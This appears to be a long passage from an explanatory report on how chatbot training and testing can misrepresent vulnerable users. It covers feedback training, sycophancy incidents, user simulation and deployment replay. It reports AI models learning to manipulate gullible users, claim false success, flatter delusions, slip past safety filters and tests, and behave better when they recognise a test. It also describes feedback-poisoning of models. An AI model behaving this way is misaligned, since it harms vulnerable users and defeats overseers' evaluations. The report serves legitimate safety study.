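Twitter provides direct evidence of such a gap. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a list of the newest tweets. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown users more tweets that agreed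 with their existing views.

Personalisation benefits some people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven. Other studies do not measure welfare. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much engagement Netflix's recommendations add, but makes no precise claims about whether viewers are better off, because different motives can lead to the same choice.

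Even a well-meant intervention can change the data a recommender learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a content moderation campaign for a social cause made a platform more engaging. The recommender learned from the way the campaign changed users' behavior, and the effect outlasted the campaign.

### What carries over to chatbots

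Selective logs, heavy-user bias and concentrated exposure can arise in any product whose users decide when and how to use it, so they should apply to chatbots too. The remedies work less well for chatbots, because a recommender chooses among existing items while a chatbot writes a reply for one person.

The items a recommender system suggests already have a public history. Chen and colleagues could use experts' lists of extremist channels, and a platform can remove a video for everyone at once. A chatbot's reply may never appear again, and the user may be the only person who ever reads it. A chatbot can also write something that fits a teenager's particular fear, while Instagram can only show her what someone has already posted. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) cites evidence that an AI may exploit social cues, such as flattering or mirroring the user,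 to raise its ratings.

Correcting for selection is also harder for chatbots. Thousands of listeners rated the same 1,000 songs, which made it possible to estimate the chance of each rating. Since almost every chatbot reply is unique, researchers would first have to sort replies into types, such as validating and challenging, and the results would depend on the types they chose. Random assignment worked well for Yahoo, where a random song wasted only half a minute of a listener's time, but it is riskier for chatbots because a random reply could endanger someone in crisis.

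Chatbot developers have one advantage over developers of recommender systems, because people tell chatbots about their lives in their own words. Recommender developers often have only clicks and viewing time to work with.

Heavy users may also affect other people more through a chatbot than through a recommender system. Someone who watches extremist videos all day mostly changes their own recommendations. But if a developer trains one chatbot model on all its users' reactions, the heaviest users can change the replies everyone receives.

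## Would training on the users' own feedback solve the problem?

If paid annotators differ from the people who use a product, a developer could train on the users' reactions instead. A companion app would then learn from lonely people roughly in proportion to their use of it, and each rating would come from the person the reply was meant for. The ratings also cost almost nothing to collect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta tried this with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold on a reply and choose a "Love" reaction. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a "Love". It combined this model with a reward model for helpfulness, trained on expert annotators' choices, and another for safety.

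The feedback still wouldn't fully represent users, because people choose whether to rate a reply, and groups that rate more often would be overrepresented. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability became more common in rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether users had become more willing to talk about their troubles or more vulnerable people had started giving ratings.

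Even a perfect match would leave a larger problem, which two sums make clear:

what training on user feedback maximises = sum over groups of (group's share of users × group's average rating)

what would serve the users = sum over groups of (group's share of users × group's average benefit)

Feedback from users can correct the proportions of different groups in the training data, but a high rating doesn't mean that the user benefited. A user may give a high rating to a reply that is pleasant but harmful, as when a chatbot agrees with the user's delusion.

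### A chatbot that learned to single out 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how much training on user ratings could worsen a model's behaviour. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk with simulated users. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings levelled off.

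They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about problems such as gambling or drug use | Support for the harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip, table or event with a tool that always failed | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
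| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model told her the plan was clever and described the theft as a loan.

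In these first tests, every simulated user would reward harmful behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. Some were exploitable, meaning that they could give harmful replies good ratings, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model could read a short background note on each user. The notes suggested that exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the other 98% appropriate advice.

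An example with invented ratings shows why. Suppose that exploitable users give encouragement a 9 and caution a 3, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and caution an 8:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating with 2% exploitable users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Cautions everyone | 7.90 |
| Encourages exploitable users and cautions the rest | 8.02 |

If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, it would get much better ratings by being cautious with everyone. Because it can, it gets slightly better ratings by singling out the exploitable users. Unlike a reward model that gives each reply one score for everyone, a chatbot that knows something about its users can satisfy a minority without displeasing the majority. This would be an advantage if the minority's ratings reflected what was good for them.

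### Why tests and safeguards missed it

In the example, singling people out raises the average rating by 0.12 points, so a developer who watched the average would see a slight improvement. The overall rate of harm would also look low. If the chatbot encouraged harm in nine out of ten conversations with exploitable users and never with anyone else, 1.8% of all conversations would contain harmful replies.

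Standard tests didn't reliably detect the behaviour either. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users) and one of toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the users were exploitable, the differences from the original disappeared. This was a failure of positivity as well as of averaging, because the test questions didn't include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

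The researchers then added ordinary safety data to each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have been more confident in a model that was still harmful.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting. When a filter stopped the booking assistant from learning to lie about its failures, the assistant learned to discourage users from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. In the therapy and political conversations,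 the filters caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still became harmful from training on borderline ones that passed.

An AI judge could recognise the openly harmful replies if given conversations like those used in training. Only the developer has those conversations, so an outside tester with a general set of questions could easily miss the problem. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, because when the researchers gave a model a private space to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

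### How realistic were the ratings?

The experiment shows that targeting can emerge, but not how often it does in real products. All the feedback came from simulated users, and every user's reaction was available for training, whereas most real users never rate a reply. The booking tool always failed, and a harmful choice in the advice conversations led to a good experience. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the 2% result comes from therapy conversations alone. The models were small by current standards, although harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

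The model learned to target gullible users even when the notes did not describe them as gullible. Williams and colleagues tested this with an even mixture of exploitable and other users. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. When the two groups began with identical messages and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it gave harmful replies to 75% of exploitable users and 20% of the others, so mistakes like these would spread the harm to people who had never rewarded it.

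Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small share of real users sometimes reward harmful replies. Real ratings suggest that some do. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations. Those with at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was also above average when the transcript suggested that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and later felt that it didn't sound like them.

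Users rated whole conversations, so they may have liked something other than the distortion. Nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply. But if they had noticed and disliked these distortions, the ratings should have been lower.

Ordinary preference training looked somewhat safer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard reward model choose the best. The chosen replies took over the user's judgement about as often as randomly selected ones. This is weak evidence, because the prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, but it suggests that replacing such a reward model with raw thumbs-ups could make a chatbot worse. Paid annotators are also harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

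### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after that experiment, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI didn't publish a version of the model trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem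 came from the ratings.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive signals from users, which it later called "the wrong call".

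The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test produced the wrong result even though its participants were ChatGPT users, so replacing paid testers with more users like them would not have helped. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

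OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models earlier, but these users would be self-selected and might like a flattering model as much as the people in the A/B test did. Giving more weight to experienced testers' doubts was probably the more useful change.

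This failure was easier to notice than the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment because the update made the model more flattering in general. If only 2% of users had met the problem, most people would have had nothing to report. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 2% would have been 10 million people. (The 2% is a setting from the experiment, not an estimate of how many real users are exploitable.)

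### A companion app trained to keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already trained on its users' behaviour in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company did this without asking anyone for an opinion. In the simplest version, it labelled a reply as good if the user sent another message and as bad if the conversation ended. Another version labelled a reply as bad if the user asked the chatbot to try again. A reward model learned to predict these labels, and the app then generated four replies to each message and showed the user the one the model scored highest.

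The company tested three reward models against the same chatbot without one, using new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. Longer conversations did not always coincide with users returning more often, so even a company that cares only about engagement has to choose which of the two to aim for.

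Chai trained on data from its own users and tested the results on them, so the source population was about as close to the user population as it could be. But the company's stated goal was retention, and the labels could penalise replies that were good for people. If a chatbot persuaded someone to go to bed or phone a friend and the conversation ended, the simplest version of the labelling would mark that reply as bad. It would mark a cliffhanger or a plea to stay as good if the user answered.

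Irvine and colleagues did not measure well-being, so their results don't show whether users were better or worse off. Williams and colleagues note that one of the best-known early cases of a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to harm himself happened on Chai's app. They suggest that training for engagement could have contributed, but they had no direct evidence. Training for engagement can also change which users supply the next round of data, as it can with recommender systems.

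### How a few users can change the model for everyone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments that one user with no special access could change what a model later told everyone else, just by using it and rating its replies. A few hundred interactions were enough to make a model repeat invented facts and false financial news or write insecure code. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary check would not have revealed the problem. Companies often assume that a large number of ratings will dilute any one person's influence, and these results show that the assumption can fail.

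The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. In the main tests, the manipulated ratings made up 10% of a training set of 2,000 examples, a much larger share than one person would normally contribute to a popular chatbot's ratings. Hillel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that the number of bad examples matters more than their share, in which case a larger dataset would offer less protection than it seems. Companies can also filter out suspicious feedback, although Hillel and colleagues don't estimate how well this works.

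The user in this study was trying to cause harm, but people can have a similar influence without meaning to. Suppose 40 people among millions discuss the same unusual delusion with a chatbot every night and give a thumbs-up whenever it agrees. Their ratings are a tiny share of the total but nearly all of those on that subject. Other users' ratings of answers about recipes and spreadsheets do little to counteract them, and the next person who starts to develop the same belief may find that the chatbot already supports it.

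### Would later ratings be better?

People may judge advice more accurately once they have seen its consequences. In support of this, Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were lower when users had already seen a decision turn out badly. But ratings stayed high among users who had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users never expressed regret. Someone with a delusion might therefore still give a thumbs-up if asked for a rating a month later.

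The best evidence on how ratings change comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

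In the first session, people rated the warmer versions about 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer versions and grown to like the colder ones more. A developer who trained only on first impressions would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. But the later ratings still favoured warmth, so waiting four weeks would have weakened the incentive to train for it without reversing it.

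Other signals moved in the opposite direction. Participants with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that giving 23 people a warmer version instead of a colder one would lead one more person to develop this pattern. Continued use would be a poor measure of benefit for these people, because they might return more often to a chatbot they enjoyed less.

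Waiting also makes training slower. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and Liu, 2025) proposes a shortcut in which a model simulates the likely consequences of a reply and an evaluator sees them before rating the reply. This method did better than ordinary preference training on tests of truthfulness and trustworthiness, and the paper's theory suggests that it can help even when the model being trained produces the simulation. But the method has a weakness for vulnerable users. A simulation that leaves out how reassurance can worsen OCD would show a relieved user, and the evaluator would approve of the reassurance.

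### Measuring well-being directly

A developer could instead ask users how lonely, anxious or satisfied they are before and after a period of use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the results of doing this differed from the ratings. The warmer versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but after a month they made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional group did no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so the gap may be due more to political conversations helping than to emotional ones harming. The participants were ordinary adults, and the effect could be different for people who seek out an AI companion.

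Such small effects are hard to use in training. A company that didn't adjust for how people felt at the start would need about 4,400 people in each half of an A/B test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A large company could manage that. But if a new version made 2% of users worse off by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the test would need about 157,000 people in each half. The company would do better to sample vulnerable users separately.

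The result would also apply to a whole version of the chatbot, but developers need to know which replies to change in training. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, note that many other things affect users' well-being, which makes it difficult to trace a change to a particular chatbot behaviour. Studies that follow people for months are hard to run on a large scale, and their results usually arrive after developers have finished the model. Denton and colleagues call for new ways to turn such results into training goals, but do not offer a tested method.

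A developer who overrides what users prefer also has to decide what is good for them. A housebound person might reasonably choose a warm chatbot even if a survey showed no improvement in loneliness, and people in different cultures disagree about what a good life involves. Denton and colleagues therefore advise against replacing preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. Sharma and colleagues go further and argue that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower people, even when the aim is to help them. This objection is strongest when people understand the choice they are making, and weaker when the chatbot has helped create the false belief behind their preference.

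Well-being scores may be more useful for checking a chatbot than for training it. Williams and colleagues warn that a model can learn to game any feedback it is trained on, which would include survey answers about well-being. A chatbot rewarded when users report feeling less lonely could learn to persuade them that they are less lonely, whether or not they have anyone else to talk to.

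## How can tests be made to reflect the people who will use a product?

Training on users' reactions can make a chatbot worse, so a developer still has to test a new model before releasing it. The developer may want to know how often the model will fail across all users, or how badly it behaves with those most at risk.

A developer needs a representative sample, in which each kind of conversation is as common as in real use, to find out how often a chatbot fails. A representative sample of 1,000 conversations might contain only one or two with a person in crisis, so the developer also needs an enriched sample, which deliberately includes many more dangerous conversations, to find out how badly the chatbot fails. The failure rate in the enriched sample is much higher than in ordinary use.

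### How often and how badly

OpenAI reports both kinds of test. It warns against reading the error rates on the hard tests described earlier as typical, because those tests are enriched. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that the hard conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models. Measurements on live traffic show how common a problem is and reflect changes in how people use the model.

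Tests built from hard cases and tests with real users can give different results. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test of emotional reliance but better in an A/B test with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement. Both results could be right if the model handled ordinary conversations better and the longest, most difficult ones worse.

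An improvement can be much larger on a hard test than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a hard mental health test with simulated users, in which 18% of GPT-5.5's replies broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a twentyfold drop. In a forecast for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the share of replies that broke the mental health policy fell by only about 40%, from roughly 0.03% to 0.02%.

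Two hard tests of the same problem can also give different results. For its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its new voice model on recordings users had agreed to share and on prompts generated from its safety policies. On emotional reliance, the share of safe replies rose from 72% to 91% with the generated prompts but fell from 88% to 82% with the recordings, although the fall wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include more persistent attempts to steer the model. A developer that invents all its test cases will probably test the most clear-cut version of a problem.

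A test can also focus on one group of users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes hard tests for under-18s in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the scores don't apply to teenagers whom ChatGPT mistakes for adults.

Tests also have to run models at the settings people use. In August 2026 OpenAI ran its safety tests on updated GPT-5.6 models at their lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use.

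### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave before anyone uses it. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the old model's.
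3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't yet tracking.
4. An AI grader checks each reply for each known problem, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with OpenAI's hard tests. Among problems whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases and the hard tests in 7. Across all 27 comparable cases, the forecasts were right in 20 and the hard tests in 16.

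The exact rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The automated audit would have caught this behavior before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but OpenAI had no other new problem on which to test the audit.

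A much simpler method is to assume that each problem will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation beat this guess on 11 of 20 problems and had no advantage overall, though it won on 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did not win on any of the three that matter most here:

| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
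|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast for emotional reliance was a small improvement, but the actual rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level. Three problems in one release are too few to show that the method is generally worse for vulnerable users.

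Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to fixable engineering differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the system, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the simulation. By July 2026, when it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2. The final step, comparing published forecasts with what happened after release, would let outsiders trust the forecasts. OpenAI couldn't do this fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation.

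Replaying real conversations also makes tests harder for models to recognise, which matters because models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labelled nearly all of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

### Can outsiders do the same?

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

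Replaying about 100,000 WildChat conversations gave rough but useful forecasts. Across three models, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better on a given problem, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders can use the same conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical.

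WildChat is a poor source for studying vulnerable users. People who knew researchers would publish their chats probably left out some sensitive matters. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An outsider could use WildChat to check how a model handles everyday questions, but not how it responds to someone who has confided in it every night for a year. Checking the latter would require conversations volunteered by users of companion apps and compared with the companies' private data.

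### Whom does a replay leave out?

A replay covers only people who already use the product, and not all of them. Williams and colleagues excluded people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. Someone who wants to talk about suicide might well choose a Temporary Chat. They also excluded all use of OpenAI's models through other companies' software, including companion apps and talking toys, whose users may differ most from ChatGPT's.

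A product for a new audience has no past conversations to replay. Before FoloToy sold its first talking bear, replaying adults' chats would have revealed little about what small children would say to it. A developer could start with a small, closely supervised release and replay the conversations from that release when it updates the model.

Rare failures are also hard to find. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a group sends 0.1% of all messages and the chatbot fails in one of every 500 replies to it. That is one failure in 500,000 messages overall, too rare for the experiments to measure, but a member of the group who sends 50 messages a day would see a failure about every ten days. Because the forecasts count replies and not people, they also can't show whether a problem affects many users once or a few users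 constantly.

More data would not help when the user's vulnerability never appears in the text, because the grader would have no more context about the user than the judge without profiles had in Kempermann and colleagues' experiment.

Replaying old conversations only partly tests how a new model handles long ones. The new model may have to continue a very long conversation, with all the earlier messages kept, but the old model wrote the earlier replies and the simulation stops after one new reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. That is reassuring about average rates, but it doesn't rule out slower changes. People might confide more in a warmer model and come back more often, leading to conversations that nobody had with the old one.

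### How realistic are simulated users?

Simulated users can fill some of these gaps. A developer can simulate a lonely 15-year-old in a conversation that runs for hundreds of messages, before the product has any customers. OpenAI now uses simulated users in its hard tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and grades every reply in the conversation instead of only the last.

The best evidence on whether such results carry over to people comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios that doctors had written, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots and others used whatever they normally would,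 usually a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers then repeated the experiment with AI-simulated patients in place of people:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. Simulated users did much better than real people, and their scores were poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about two or three points higher at choosing what to do, and no higher at naming a condition. The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated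 users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

One reason is that people leave things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the user began with incomplete information, and added to it later in only seven of those. The chatbots in this study date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, but they are not necessarily better at simulating users.

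*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the simulated customer's place in a standard test of customer-service chatbots. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. The simulated customers gave all their details at once, showed little uncertainty and seldom objected when the chatbot made a mistake. More capable models didn't reliably make more realistic customers.

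Simulated users can also resemble some groups more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot's success rates with simulated customers and with people. The average gap was about 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing the simulator shifted the measured success rate by up to nine points.

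These customers were returning parcels and changing flights, so the results may not apply directly to people in distress. But the same weakness could easily matter more with them. A simulated teenager whose instructions mention anorexia will probably bring it up, while a real one may hide it, so the simulation would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Adversarial simulated users, such as those in SIM-VAIL, make it look less safe than it is. Simulated users are therefore better for finding failures and comparing models than for estimating how often failures happen.

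A developer can check simulated conversations against real ones with the same kind of person. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a method for this, using 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of chatbot use. The method compares whole sets of conversations, because each simulated conversation can look realistic on its own even if the set lacks the variety of real ones.

### Studying minors and people in crisis

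Some questions can only be answered by testing with real people, and those it matters most to include, such as people who are ill, are the hardest to study ethically. To limit the risk to participants, Bean and colleagues recruited only adults and used written scenarios. They acknowledge that scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of having the symptoms. They recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after chatbots succeed with scenarios.

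Research on distress could proceed similarly. A developer could begin with clinicians and people who have recovered from a crisis, then study lonely but stable volunteers, with someone monitoring them and clear rules for stopping. Assigning a suicidal person to an untested chatbot would be wrong at any stage, and someone in acute crisis may be unable to give meaningful consent.

Studies of minors usually need a parent's permission, so teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, or who turn to a chatbot because of problems with them, are unlikely to take part. Even a well-run study would probably include too many teenagers with supportive families.

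OpenAI avoids having to recruit testers for its under-18 tests by reusing difficult examples from real use. It also had red-teamers test its voice models with a "child-coded voice". This can show how a model reacts to someone who sounds like a child, but not what a child would ask or believe.

Leaving these groups out of research doesn't protect them from the product. A company that won't study people in crisis still releases its chatbot to them, and its A/B tests may already expose them to different versions without anyone following up. For example, OpenAI's early tests of GPT-5.1 measured bad replies in sensitive situations but not what happened to the users afterwards. Researchers could instead follow consenting people who already use a product and offer help to anyone who gets worse. This would add little risk and provide evidence that replays and simulated users can't.

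### Sampling a small group on purpose

A developer can make a test both enriched and representative by sampling a small group heavily, then reweighting the results to match the real users. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for rare failures.

Suppose that 1% of a product's conversations are with vulnerable users, and that the chatbot gives a bad reply in 20% of those conversations and 5% of the others (invented figures). The developer can afford to grade 1,000 conversations. If it draws them at random, only about ten will be with vulnerable users. If it takes 500 from each group, it has to reweight them:

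overall rate = 0.01 × vulnerable users' rate + 0.99 × everyone else's rate

Without the weights, the average would be 12.5%, more than twice the true figure of 5.15%. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for each design:

| Vulnerable users' conversations | Other conversations | Margin for vulnerable users | Margin for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 (random sample) | About 990 | ±25 points | ±1.4 points |
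| 200 | 800 | ±5.5 points | ±1.5 points |
| 500 | 500 | ±3.5 points | ±1.9 points |

With 500 conversations from each group, the estimate for vulnerable users is seven times as precise as in the random sample. The overall estimate is only about as precise as one from 520 random conversations, because the 500 conversations with other users get nearly all the weight. Sampling 200 conversations with vulnerable users and 800 with other users is a good compromise, since it makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise.

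The enriched test is also more useful if the audience changes. Suppose another company puts the same model in a companion app where 30% of conversations are with vulnerable users. If the failure rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%. The test with 500 from each group would estimate this rate to within about 1.7 percentage points, while the random sample would estimate it only to within about 7.5. But a new persona could change the rates within the groups, so the company would still have to test its own version.

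Finding the 500 conversations is the hard part. A developer would have to screen about 50,000 randomly chosen ones, and a classifier would detect only the users whose vulnerability shows in the text. The vulnerable users it missed would be counted in the other group and slightly raise that group's failure rate. A short questionnaire given to a sample of users would find some of them, but only those willing to answer.

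### What a developer could publish

Companies could publish enough for outsiders to do this calculation themselves. A report on a companion app might look like this (all figures invented):

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended users | Adults who want entertainment or company |
| Observed users | 8% probably under 18; 30% of adults lonely, according to a survey that 15% of users answered |
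| Use by group | Lonely adults send 45% of adults' messages |
| Results by group | Bad replies in 20% of conversations with lonely adults (±3.5 points) and 5% with other adults (±1.9 points) |
| Not tested | Under-18s, people who opted out of sharing data, conversations longer than 200 messages |

Comparing the intended users with the observed users would be informative even without test results. In this example, 8% of users are younger than the company intended, and the company has no test results for them, so it would need either a test for minors or a better age check.

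OpenAI publishes several of these pieces, including estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress each week, scores on hard tests for under-18s, and forecasts for ordinary traffic. But the estimates count users, the forecasts count replies, and the hard tests don't measure frequency, so nobody outside the company can combine them into a failure rate for each group. For that, OpenAI would have to report how many conversations each group has and how often the model fails in a random sample of those conversations.

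## Should a model respond differently to users who may be vulnerable?

A developer that finds its chatbot failing vulnerable users can make it more careful with everyone, make it more careful when a conversation shows signs of trouble, or give a known group such as minors a separate mode. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company originally specified "a single ideal model behavior for all of our users", then added protections for users it knew to be under 18.

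### One cautious default for everyone

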